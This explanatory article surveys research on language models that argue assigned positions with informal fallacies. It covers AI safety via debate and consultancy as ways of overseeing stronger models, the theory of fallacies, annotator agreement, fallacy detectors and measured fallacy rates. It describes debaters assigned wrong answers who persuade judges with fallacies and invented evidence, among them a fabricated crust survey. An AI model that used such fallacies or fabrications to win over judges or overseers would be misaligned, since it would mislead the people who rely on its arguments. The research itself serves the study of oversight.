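# Fallacious persuasion by language models arguing assigned positions

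## What does it mean for a model to argue an assigned position fallaciously?

Large language models, the text-generating AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can argue for almost any claim on request. An assigned position is a claim or answer that someone tells a model to defend, regardless of whether it is true or the model would endorse it. The model may defend it with good reasons, but it may also use informal fallacies, which are arguments flawed in their content or their use in the discussion rather than in their logical form.

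A formal fallacy is an argument whose form is invalid whatever its subject, such as "If it rained, the street is wet; it did not rain; so the street is not wet." An informal fallacy is faulty because of its content. Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*, give the example "I've never had the flu because I take my vitamins every day." Replacing "flu" with "scurvy" makes the sentence far more sensible without changing its form, so the fault must lie in what it claims about vitamins and flu. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* also distinguishes the two kinds by form and content, and adds that an argument's purpose can matter too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* roughly defines a fallacy of either kind as an argument that seems better than it really is.

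### Where models receive a position

In the simplest case, a persuasion experiment, a model tries to change someone's mind and researchers measure how often it succeeds. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions while chatting with a persuader, who was either another person or Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct or incorrect answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they argued for.

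Some assigned positions concern questions with no agreed correct answer. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either OpenAI's GPT-4 or another person on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and assigned the sides at random. They borrowed the format (opening, rebuttal, conclusion) from competitive academic debating, where people routinely argue for sides they did not choose. Mouchel and colleagues use a simpler task, in which they give a model a topic and a stance and ask for one short argument, with no opponent and nobody to convince.

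Positions also matter in AI oversight, the work of checking whether an AI system's outputs are correct and safe. Oversight is hard when the system knows more than the person checking it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, who would need to follow the argument but not to find the answer alone. In debate, two models, called debaters, argue opposite answers, and a less capable or less informed judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks one.

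### Debate and consultancy, step by step

In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, both debaters see a question, state their answers and take turns making statements, and then the judge names a winner. The debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. In their experiments, though, the researchers made one debater honest and the other a liar. They reasoned that if the honest debater beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy. Many later experiments also assign the answers. One exception is the "open debate" that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes, where one debater picks a position and the other has to oppose it.

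In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran a version with assigned answers that shows all the parts. Most of their debaters were people, many from New York University's debate team, and some were GPT-4.

1. **Question.** The researchers choose a hard reading-comprehension question about a science fiction story. The debaters can read the story and the judge cannot. This is an information asymmetry, and it stands in for the gap in knowledge between a future AI system and its human overseer.
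2. **Two answers.** One is correct. The other is the wrong answer that earlier readers found most tempting.
3. **Assignment.** Each debater receives one of the answers at random.
4. **Rounds.** The judge writes down an initial probability for each answer. Both debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's, and after that the judge and the debaters take turns. A turn holds up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotes from the story that the software certifies as genuine.
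5. **Verdict.** The judge updates the probabilities on every turn and decides when to stop.
6. **Reward.** Each debater scores log₂ *p*, where *p* is the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. The judge scores log₂ of the final probability for the *correct* answer, minus 0.05 for each time the judge extended the debate.

Suppose the judge extends the debate three times and ends by assigning 80 percent probability to the correct answer. The judge scores log₂ 0.8 − 0.15, or about −0.47, where zero would be perfect. The debater with the correct answer scores log₂ 0.8, about −0.32, and the debater with the wrong one scores log₂ 0.2, about −2.32. Only the judge's formula takes into account which answer is correct, since a debater is scored entirely on the probability the judge finally assigns to that debater's answer.

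This experiment used the scores for leaderboards of human players. If developers used debate to train a model, they would be rewarding the model for winning. The 2018 proposal makes the game zero-sum, so one side's gain equals the other side's loss. Under the logarithmic rule, the gain and loss differ in size, but anything that helps one debater still hurts the other.

Researchers vary nearly all of these details. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) uses detective stories in which one model accuses the culprit and the other accuses an innocent suspect, over six turns and with the same facts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) assigns one debater a true statement about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft, and the other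 a false one. Each debater gets three turns of at most 100 words. This set-up hides no text from the judge. The gap between debater and judge comes from having a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, argue before weaker models or people without expertise.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, which has no opposing debater. One model, the consultant, argues for one of the two answers, with a 50 percent chance of being assigned the wrong one. The judge asks questions and then decides. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's character limits so that a round contained as much argument as a round of debate. They meant consultancy as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this method teaches a model to sound truthful, whether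 or not its answers are true. A real model trained this way may well be right more than half the time, so consultancy is deliberately pessimistic.

### The fallacies that recur

Studies of language models use overlapping lists of fallacies. Mouchel and colleagues use thirteen types, and *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses ten. The latter study tests whether models abandon correct answers when given fallacious arguments against them. The table covers the types that come up most often. Its definitions mostly follow Shen and colleagues and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and its examples are lines a debater might use in favor of school uniforms.

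| Fallacy | What the arguer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Straw man | Distorts the opponent's view, then attacks the distortion | "My opponent wants pupils to choose their clothes, so she wants schools without rules." |
| Ad hominem | Attacks the person in place of the argument | "He was expelled from school himself, so we can ignore his objection." |
| Red herring | Diverts attention to something irrelevant | "Why discuss what uniforms cost when school lunches are so unhealthy?" |
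| Whataboutism | Answers a criticism by pointing to some other fault, often the critic's own | "You say uniforms are expensive, but what about the phone you bought your son?" |
| False dilemma | Presents two options when there are more | "Either we require uniforms or we accept bullying over clothes." |
| Hasty generalization | Draws a general conclusion from too little evidence | "Both pupils I asked like their uniforms, so pupils like uniforms." |
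| False cause | Asserts a causal link without good grounds | "Truancy fell after the school brought in uniforms, so uniforms reduce truancy." |
| Slippery slope | Claims without evidence that a small step must end in an extreme result | "Let them choose their shoes and soon they will choose their lessons, and then nobody will learn." |
| Appeal to authority | Relies on an authority who is irrelevant, fake or no substitute for evidence | "A famous footballer supports uniforms, so they must help children learn." |
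| Circular reasoning | Assumes the conclusion as a premise | "Uniforms are good for pupils because pupils benefit from wearing them." |
| Equivocation | Uses one word in two senses | "Everyone wants uniform standards in schools, so everyone wants uniforms." |

Names for fallacies vary between authors. "Faulty generalization" is hasty generalization, "begging the question" usually means circular reasoning, and *post hoc ergo propter hoc* ("after this, therefore because of this") is the best-known form of false cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has no separate entry for whataboutism among its core fallacies. The closest fallacy it describes is *tu quoque*, which means rejecting advice because the adviser does not follow it. An argument can also match the pattern of a fallacy without being fallacious. For example, an appeal to a relevant expert is often good evidence.

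### Fallacy, fabrication and persuasion toward a falsehood

A model might have to defend the position that oxygen is the most abundant element in the Earth's crust. This is true, and a short argument for it is sound, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Oxygen makes up about 46 percent of the crust by mass and silicon about 28 percent. That leaves about 26 percent for everything else, so no other element can exceed oxygen.

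The model could instead write, "Oxygen makes up a fifth of the air and most of the weight of water, so it must be the most abundant element in rock too." Both facts and the conclusion are true, but the argument is a hasty generalization because the composition of air and water is very poor evidence about rock.

Or the model could write: "A drilling survey at 400 sites found that oxygen makes up 61 percent of the crust, so it is the most abundant element." If oxygen made up 61 percent, the conclusion would have to be true, so the reasoning is valid. But the model invented the survey, which makes this a fabrication, a factual claim that the arguer makes up.

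Someone who accepts any of these three arguments ends up with a true belief about which element is most abundant, even though two of the arguments are bad.

If the model is assigned silicon instead, it has no sound argument to make, because a sound argument cannot have a false conclusion. It can still make either sort of bad argument, and Shen and colleagues include both in their data. One passage cites an invented "Granite Analysis Project" that supposedly found the crust to be 55.4 percent silicon. Another argues from the silicon-rich sand of the Sahara that silicon must dominate the whole crust. Desert sand is rich in silicon, although quartz, its main mineral, contains more oxygen by weight. A listener who switches from oxygen to silicon after reading either passage has been persuaded of a falsehood.

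Fallacy therefore concerns the reasoning, fabrication concerns the facts the arguer supplies, and persuasion toward a falsehood concerns what the audience believes afterwards. Each can occur without the others. For example, a persuader who only repeats the assigned wrong answer confidently has made no argument and invented no evidence, but may still convince the audience.

Studies often blur these distinctions. The experiment in *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (2023) tells a model to strengthen its case with fallacies and lists "False information" among them, next to ad hominem and straw man. Shen and colleagues build their fallacious arguments from a mixture of true and forged facts, so when a model gives up the right answer in their test, the cause may be the bad reasoning, the fake evidence, or both. Liu, Salvi and colleagues speak of "truthful" and "deceptive" persuasion,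 but the labels depend only on whether the assigned answer was correct, so a "truthful" persuader can still argue terribly. The detective debates of Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues separate false facts, bad reasoning and wrong conclusions more clearly. The researchers forbid both debaters to invent facts, and they add fallacies sometimes to the case against the culprit and sometimes to the case against the innocent suspect.

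Some overlap between fallacies and false claims is unavoidable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a false dilemma rests on the false premise that only two options exist. A model that cites a nonexistent professor fabricates a fact and, by the definition Shen and colleagues use, also commits an appeal to authority.

### Why the assignment matters

A debater with the wrong answer can honestly point out gaps in the evidence or attack a weak argument from the other side. But it has no sound argument for the answer itself, and the scoring rule still rewards it for persuading the judge. Under the rule Michael and colleagues use, raising the judge's probability for the wrong answer from 20 to 50 percent lifts that debater's score from −2.32 to −1, whether it does so with a straw man or a good argument. Certified quotes make it harder to fake evidence from the story, but no comparable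 check exists for bad reasoning, so somebody has to notice it. The debater with the correct answer faces the same scoring rule, so it also gains from a fallacy that persuades the judge.

Defending the wrong side seems to be harder. Michael and colleagues withheld both speeches from the judge until both were finished, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write and the delay could have given the answer away. Carro and colleagues required their debaters to keep to one consistent line of argument, because they feared that models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift toward a shared position and express the same content in different words. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) also reports that models persuade better when they argue for what they already believe.

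All this limits what we can learn from an experiment with assigned sides. A model that argues badly for an assigned answer might not argue that way for one it chose, and in the original proposal the debaters choose their own answers.

Irving and colleagues base debate on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If they are right, a debater who relies on a fallacy or an invented fact is easy to refute, and training debaters to win should also train them to be honest.

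## When is an argument a fallacy, and can fallacies be counted reliably?

To measure how often models argue fallaciously, researchers have to decide which arguments count as fallacies and then find them in text. Philosophers disagree about what makes an argument a fallacy. Annotators also disagree about which passages contain fallacies, and the software that sometimes replaces annotators makes errors.

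Two short arguments are a useful test of the philosophical accounts of fallacy. A debater defending the position that oxygen is the most abundant element in the Earth's crust might write, "A geochemist who has measured rock for thirty years says it is oxygen, so it is oxygen." Another might write, "A famous footballer says it is oxygen, so it is oxygen." Both appeal to an authority and reach the same true conclusion. A good account should explain why only the footballer's word is a poor reason to believe it.

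### "Seems valid but is not"

In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin wrote that almost every account since Aristotle had defined a fallacious argument as "one that seems to be valid but is not so." He complained that textbooks repeated the same lists and stock examples without a unifying theory. In *The Straw Thing of Fallacy Theory* (2002), Hansen questioned Hamblin's history by checking how many definitions in older and newer logic books fit his description.

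The definition does not work well. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Circular reasoning is valid, because a premise that repeats the conclusion cannot be true while the conclusion is false, yet nearly every list of fallacies includes it. The geochemist argument is invalid, because experts are sometimes wrong, but the footballer argument is invalid too, so we cannot use validity to distinguish them.

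The same problem appears in *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023), a collection of texts for testing fallacy detection. It defines a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion. Taken literally, that definition would make the geochemist argument and most medical advice fallacious. But the annotators also had to fill in a template for the specific fallacy they thought they had found, which is a much narrower test.

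One way to repair the definition of a fallacy is to replace "valid" with "correct." According to Hansen (2024), in *Notes to Fallacies*, the philosopher Douglas Walton did this in 2010, following an earlier textbook by Irving Copi. Good arguments that fall short of proof then don't count as fallacies, but the definition still needs an account of what makes an argument correct.

### Critical questions and rules of discussion

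Walton defines fallacies using the recurring patterns of everyday reasoning, which he called argumentation schemes. Each scheme comes with critical questions that a good argument of that kind must satisfy. For an appeal to expert opinion, they include whether the person is an expert and whether the claim falls within that person's field. An argument that fails one of the questions in a characteristic way is a fallacy. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a climate argument that is fine when it cites a climatologist but fallacious when it cites a talk-show host.

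Walton's account classifies the test pair correctly, since the geochemist passes these questions and the footballer fails them. It is harder to apply to a geochemist who works for a mining company, or one whose colleagues mostly disagree. Longer versions of the scheme include questions about bias and about what other experts think, but they don't specify how much bias is too much. Walton's catalogue has about sixty schemes, and Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026), in *Beyond Logical Forms*, point out that these do not match fallacies one to one and leave many fallacies out. Singh and colleagues needed schemes for eight common fallacies and found a direct match for five, with false dilemma among those without one.

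The Dutch argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst looked at the exchange around the argument. They proposed ten rules for a discussion in which two parties try to settle a disagreement on its merits, and they counted any move that breaks a rule as a fallacy. The footballer argument breaks the rule that people must use an appropriate kind of argument and use it properly. The geochemist would also break a rule if she answered a challenge with "I am the expert, take my word for it," because she would be evading her duty to defend what she has said. If she told her opponent that laypeople have no business questioning her, she would break the rule against preventing the other side from raising doubts.

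This account partly suits debate, because some fallacies exist only in an exchange. For example, nobody can tell whether a debater has set up a straw man without knowing what the opponent said. But the rules are meant for people who want to resolve a disagreement, while a debater with an assigned position is rewarded for winning. Many annotators also see only a single passage without the surrounding exchange, so they cannot apply most of the rules.

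### Fallacies as weak arguments

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford rejected the idea that some forms of argument are inherently bad. In *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) matched each of three classic fallacies (the argument from ignorance, circular reasoning and the slippery slope) with widely accepted arguments of the same structure, so the fault had to lie in the content of the bad examples. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, developed this into a theory in which an argument's strength depends on its content and is measured using probability theory.

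For an appeal to authority, the key quantity is the likelihood ratio. It is the probability that the source would make the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that the source would make it if it were false. Bayes' rule then says:

odds after hearing the source = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a judge starts with a probability of 0.5 that the answer is oxygen, which is odds of 1 to 1. The geochemist would say "oxygen" with probability 0.8 if that were right and 0.2 if it were wrong, so this testimony multiplies the odds by 4 and raises the judge's probability to 0.80. The footballer is mostly guessing and would say "oxygen" with probability 0.55 if it were right and 0.50 if it were wrong, so this testimony multiplies the odds by 1.1 and raises the probability to only 0.52. Both arguments have the same form, but only the geochemist's gives the judge much reason to believe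 the answer is oxygen.

A strong argument can still leave its conclusion unlikely if the judge's initial probability was low. A judge who began at 0.1 would reach only 0.31 after hearing the geochemist.

This handles the cases that were awkward for Walton. A mining company's geochemist might sometimes say what her employer wants to hear, which lowers the ratio, but not to 1. Hahn, Harris and Corner argue in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that traditional approaches offered little on the reliability of sources, and that the Bayesian approach can capture it. In *Bayesian Informal Logic and Fallacy*, Korb applies the same principles to a range of traditional fallacies and finds more merit in them than people usually grant.

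The Bayesian account depends on probabilities that are hard to establish. Nobody has measured how often footballers are right about geochemistry, for example, so two careful judges could pick different numbers. The account also sets no threshold between a weak argument and a fallacious one. A source with a likelihood ratio of 2 moves the judge from 0.50 to 0.67, and anyone who counts fallacies has to decide which side of the threshold that falls on, usually without stating the decision. Walton's critical questions are probably more practical for annotators, but the Bayesian account explains why competent annotators will keep disagreeing about borderline cases.

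### Is it a fallacy to present only one side?

A debater with an assigned position leaves out evidence that hurts it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists suppressed evidence as a fallacy. *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025) includes "cherry picking" among the twenty types its annotators looked for, and defines it as choosing the findings that support a position and dismissing those that don't. But lawyers do this routinely, and a debate has two sides largely so that each can present the evidence the other omits.

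A quoted expert opinion is weaker evidence when the debater could choose which expert to quote. If ten geochemists have given independent opinions, each as reliable as before (a 0.8 chance of supporting a true claim and a 0.2 chance of supporting a false one), a debater who may quote any of them needs only one supporter. The debater is practically certain to find one if the claim is true, and the chance is still 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89, if it is false. The likelihood ratio of finding a supporter is therefore about 1.12. By Bayes' rule, a judge who knows how the debater found the quote should raise the claim's probability from 0.50 to only 0.53, while one who thinks the geochemist was picked at random will raise it to 0.80.

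The quote is genuine and the expert is real, so neither checking the facts nor asking Walton's two basic questions would reveal a problem. The judge makes a mistake if they treat the selected quote as a random one. Selection alone therefore doesn't seem to be a fallacy when everybody knows the arguer has an assigned side. It becomes one when the argument depends on the selection being complete or typical, as in "geochemists agree that it is oxygen." The same selection does more damage in consultancy than in debate because there is no opponent to quote the other nine, even though the argument is no more fallacious.

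Whether omission counts as a fallacy can affect the total more than anything else. Annotators who count it can mark almost any competent piece of advocacy as fallacious. They also can't identify an omission without knowing what material the arguer had to choose from. Of the twenty fallacy types in the study by Ramponi and colleagues, the two annotators agreed least on cherry picking.

### How people mark fallacies

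To annotate fallacies, researchers usually choose a list of them and define each one. Annotators read a text, mark any passage that contains a fallacy and label it with a name from the list. They then compare their annotations and either settle on one answer or keep their disagreements in the data.

Labelling fallacies is slow. Helwe and colleagues spent an average of 12 minutes annotating each of 200 texts from online discussions, quizzes and political debates. When two labels seemed equally defensible, they kept both. One of their examples is the argument that a candidate will win the next New Hampshire primary because they won the last one. An annotator could call that a false cause, or could say that past victory does help but the arguer has ignored everything else. All 200 texts came from earlier datasets and already had labels. The new labels at least roughly matched the old ones for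 71.5 percent of the texts, and much of the difference came from using another list of fallacies.

Ramponi and colleagues had two experts label the fallacies in 1,440 Italian social media posts about migration, climate change and public health. Over five rounds of annotation and discussion, which took about 380 hours, the experts corrected slips of attention but kept real differences of interpretation. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their final agreement was 0.62 on where the fallacies were and 0.54 when they also had to name them, so more of the disagreement came from finding the fallacies than from naming them.

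The number of fallacies counted depends heavily on which types are on the list. Each expert marked nearly four fallacies per post on average, but the list included loaded language, which accounted for 2,484 of the 11,064 marked passages, compared with 20 for circular reasoning. Helwe and colleagues left out flag waving and repetition because they considered them rhetorical techniques, not fallacies. Ramponi and colleagues' short definition of appeal to authority does not distinguish genuine authorities from false ones, so the appeals to the geochemist and the footballer would both count as fallacies.

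### Measuring agreement when fallacies are rare

Raw agreement, the share of arguments on which two annotators give the same answer, can look good by luck. If both annotators call nearly everything fine, they will agree most of the time without looking very hard. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would match if each assigned labels at random but used each label at the same rate as before. When fallacies are rare, chance agreement is high. This leaves a smaller range between chance and perfect agreement, so each disagreement lowers the chance-corrected score more. The table shows three pairs of annotators who each read 100 arguments and disagree about ten.

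| Fallacies each annotator marks | Marked by both | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 5 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

In the middle row, each annotator calls 10 percent of the arguments fallacious. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Gwet's AC1 uses an estimate of chance agreement that does not rise when one label dominates. Singh and colleagues therefore preferred it when most of the items their annotators checked turned out to be valid.

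AC1 can overstate agreement, though. In the bottom row it is 0.89 for two people who never marked the same fallacy. Positive agreement is more informative here. It is twice the number of fallacies both people marked, divided by the total number of marks they made. A low kappa for a rare label results partly from the formula, but it can also mean that annotators agree about the easy arguments and not about the fallacies. In another check by Singh and colleagues, two annotators looking for a rare kind of argument had a kappa of 0.74 and an AC1 of 0.82, but their positive agreement on the rare kind was only 0.50.

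Agreement figures also depend on whether researchers compute them before or after annotators discuss and reconcile their answers. Helwe and colleagues cite a study of propaganda techniques in news articles in which agreement was 0.26 before this step and 0.60 after it.

### Teaching models to name fallacies

Human annotation is too expensive for thousands of debate speeches, so researchers have tried to automate it. In *Logical Fallacy Detection*, Jin, Lalwani and colleagues (2022) built LOGIC, a dataset of 2,449 examples of thirteen fallacies, mostly from quiz websites for students. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds. Language models with no special training scored between 9 and 14 percent, about the same as random guessing. The best ordinary model they trained on the examples reached 53 percent.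 Replacing repeated content words with placeholders, so that the model would rely on the argument's structure, raised that to 59 percent.

MAFALDA was harder, partly because models also had to locate the fallacy. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, scored 0.63 at judging whether a passage was fallacious and 0.14 at identifying the exact type. Four people who annotated twenty of the texts averaged 0.75 and 0.19. They matched each other even less well than they matched the official answers. When Helwe and colleagues treated each person's answers in turn as the correct ones, the scores on exact types were 0.14 or lower.

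Better prompts have since raised the scores. In *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, Jeong, Jang and Park (2025) had a model first write a counterargument, an explanation and a statement of the argument's goal, and then use questions based on these to classify the argument. GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.37 on LOGIC and from 0.11 to 0.71 on a set of climate articles. Papadopulos and colleagues had models extract typical patterns from known fallacies and put these in the prompt. On LOGIC, six models got between 56 and 63 percent right without the patterns, and the best set-up reached 74 percent.

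The task gets harder again with 232 fallacy types to choose from. In *Follow My Lead*, Wang, Bansal and colleagues (2025) found that three models named 42 to 44 percent of the fallacies correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 63 percent after the researchers broke each definition into yes-or-no steps and added a map of fallacies that models tend to confuse. But they drew the map from errors on the same test statements, so some of the gain may not carry over to new ones.

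Many of the remaining answers marked wrong are defensible. In one LOGIC example, a doctor defends a drug because the department has used it for years with good results. The official label is irrelevant authority, and the model called it an appeal to popularity. When Papadopulos and colleagues let a model offer five candidate labels, the official one was among them 88.5 percent of the time. The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well score higher, but their scores will still be limited by labels that experts would dispute.

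### Why detectors flag good arguments

The accuracy of a fallacy rate depends less on whether a detector names each fallacy correctly than on whether it avoids flagging legitimate arguments. The LOGIC dataset cannot test this because it contains only fallacies. *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (2024) uses sentences from SNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs for testing inference, as its non-fallacious examples. Distinguishing these from quiz-book fallacies may require no understanding of fallacies.

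Singh (2026) reported a harder test in *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, a paper from a 2026 student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The test used 150 fallacious and 150 legitimate arguments, mostly from Reddit. About 60 percent of the legitimate arguments contained phrases that often appear in fallacies, such as "experts say" or "therefore." A classifier trained on CoCoLoFa, a standard set of news comments, flagged 64 percent of the legitimate arguments as fallacious. An authoritative tone was one of the features that triggered a flag. One legitimate argument it flagged was that studies show exercise is good for the heart, so the speaker should go to the gym more.

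Singh then added 703 pairs of arguments to the training data. The arguments in each pair had the same topic and tone, but one was well reasoned and the other badly reasoned. False alarms fell to 27 percent. Two of Meta's Llama models did better or much worse than this, depending on the wording of the prompt.

| Detector | Fallacies caught | Legitimate arguments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on CoCoLoFa | 84% | 64% |
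| Same, with the added pairs | 95% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, detailed instructions | 98% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one-line question | 99% | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, detailed instructions | 99% | 19% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, one-line question | 100% | 74% |

In the later paper, cited above in the discussion of Walton's schemes, Singh and two colleagues looked for the cause. They suspected that classifiers learn to recognize a scheme, such as an appeal to an expert, but not to check whether the arguer has used it properly. Existing benchmarks could not reveal this because they contain few legitimate arguments that use the same scheme as a fallacy. Annotators found only three in a sample of 183 items labeled "valid" or "none" from four datasets.

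To supply the missing arguments, the researchers had a model write two legitimate arguments on the same topic as each fallacy, one with the same scheme and one with a different scheme. Human annotators checked 72 of the same-scheme arguments and confirmed 67 as valid. A classifier that flagged 17 percent of the benchmark's own valid items flagged 59 percent of these. It was identifying schemes correctly but treating them as fallacies, since it gave the different-scheme arguments the fallacy label associated with their own scheme 86 percent of the time.

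Newer language models show a milder version of this pattern. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 24 percent of the benchmark's valid items and 38 percent of the same-scheme arguments. When the prompt asked only whether there was a fallacy, not which type, the gap reversed. Singh and colleagues warn that rates from arguments written for a test do not predict how a detector will behave in use. The classifier flagged seven of the thirteen legitimate same-scheme arguments they found in the original datasets, but that is a small sample. Both papers share a lead author, so an independent replication would help.

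Debaters constantly cite experts, predict consequences and lay out alternatives, which are the kinds of argument these detectors misread. Taking a vote among several models may not solve this. *ForEx* (2026) adds a fallacy label when at least half of a group of models assign it, after excluding models whose labels look unusual. That removes the quirks of a single model, but if most of the models mistake a good appeal to authority for a bad one, the wrong label will still be added.

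### Correcting for a detector's errors

If researchers know how often a detector errs, they can work back from the flagged rate to the true one. Epidemiologists do the same with imperfect medical tests. Flags come from fallacies the detector catches and from legitimate arguments it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = (true rate × share of fallacies caught) + ((1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

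true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of fallacies caught − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a detector flags 21 percent of a model's arguments, catches 80 percent of real fallacies and wrongly flags 15 percent of legitimate arguments. These error rates are illustrative. The true rate of fallacious arguments is then (0.21 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15), or about 9 percent. Among 1,000 arguments, about 92 contain a fallacy, and the detector catches 74 of them. It also flags 136 of the 908 legitimate arguments, so nearly two thirds of its 210 flags are wrong.

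The estimated true rate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate were 10 percent, the true rate would be about 16 percent, and at 20 percent it would be under 2 percent. With the 27 percent that Singh measured for the improved classifier, the formula gives a negative rate, which is impossible and shows that error rates from one set of arguments don't transfer safely to another. Researchers need people to check a sample of the arguments they are studying, including ones the detector did not flag.

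### What a reported fallacy rate can show

Without a detector's error rates, we can tell little from the share of arguments it flags about how often a model commits fallacies. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of fallacies and flags 21 percent of arguments. The true rate could be 26 percent if the detector never raises a false alarm, or zero if every flag is a false alarm. When people mark the fallacies, the uncertainty comes more from the list of fallacies and how strictly the annotators apply it. A rate of 20 percent then means that these annotators, using these definitions, judged a fifth of the arguments fallacious.

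Comparisons between models are safer, because if the same detector makes the same kinds of error on both, the one with more fallacies will still get more flags, although the gap will look smaller than it is. In the example above, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 6.5 points.

But the detector's error rates have to be the same, and tone can change them. Suppose two models both commit fallacies in 9 percent of their arguments. One writes plainly, and the detector wrongly flags 10 percent of its legitimate arguments. The other sounds authoritative and constantly cites experts, and the detector wrongly flags 30 percent of its legitimate arguments. If the detector catches 80 percent of each model's fallacies, it flags 16 percent of the first model's arguments and 35 percent of the second's. A reader would conclude that the second model commits fallacies about twice as often, when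 the two differ only in style. The same thing could happen when comparing one model before and after training, if the training changed its tone.

Length causes a similar problem, because a fallacy rate is the share of arguments with at least one fallacy. If every sentence had an independent 5 percent chance of containing one, a three-sentence argument would have a 14 percent chance of being counted and a twelve-sentence argument 46 percent. Comparing short persuasive messages with long debate speeches therefore requires a rate per sentence, unless the arguments sampled from each are of similar length.

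## How often do models use fallacies when given a side, and which ones?

Researchers have measured this in two ways. Some assign a model a position, ask for an argument and count any unrequested fallacies. Others ask the model for a fallacy and record whether it writes one. The counts of unrequested fallacies come from old or small models and range from a fifth of arguments to more than half. For newer models, the best figures are for requested fallacies, which provide very little evidence of how a model argues when it isn't asked for one.

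### Unasked fallacies in short arguments

Mouchel and colleagues asked three models to write an argument for an assigned stance on each of 100 topics. The models were ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and the small, 7-billion-parameter versions of Mistral and Llama-2. GPT-4 then checked each argument for fallacies from a list, with the option of answering that there was none. It classified 21 percent of ChatGPT's arguments as fallacious, 38 percent of Mistral's and 55 percent of Llama-2's.

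The researchers then repeated the test with a warning in the prompt that defined logical fallacies, gave two examples and told the model not to commit any. The table shows how many of each model's 100 arguments contained each fallacy, without and with the warning.

| Fallacy | ChatGPT | ChatGPT, warned | Mistral | Mistral, warned | Llama-2 | Llama-2, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 3 | 0 | 21 | 2 | 29 | 5 |
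| Hasty generalization | 9 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| False cause | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| All others | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 21 | 14 | 38 | 18 | 55 | 21 |

Circular reasoning accounts for most of the difference between the models. Without it, the fallacy rates would be 18 percent for ChatGPT, 17 percent for Mistral and 26 percent for Llama-2. The study covers only short arguments, 5 to 20 words long in its dataset, and a weak model with so little room can easily restate the topic with "because" in the middle. One of the paper's illustrations argues that AI harms employment because it is bad for the job market. This looks more like a failure to come up with a reason than a rhetorical trick. Circular reasoning is also easy to fix, since the warning removed nearly all of it but barely changed the rates of hasty generalization and false cause. Giving Llama-2 relevant Wikipedia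 passages also reduced its total fallacy rate, to 37 percent.

Crowdworkers usually accepted GPT-4's labels, but independent readers might well have chosen others. When the researchers showed workers the labels and asked whether they agreed, the majority of three workers sided with GPT-4 95.5 percent of the time. However, people who see an answer first tend to go along with it. In an earlier attempt, workers labeled 200 arguments themselves, and at least two of the three chose the same label for only 47 percent of them. The researchers also labeled 200 arguments and found irrelevant premises more often than GPT-4 did.

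The sample is also small. With 21 fallacies in 100 arguments, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 14 to 30 percent. All three models date from 2023, so these numbers are mostly of historical interest. They do show that a model can regularly produce fallacies without being told to mislead and without an opponent.

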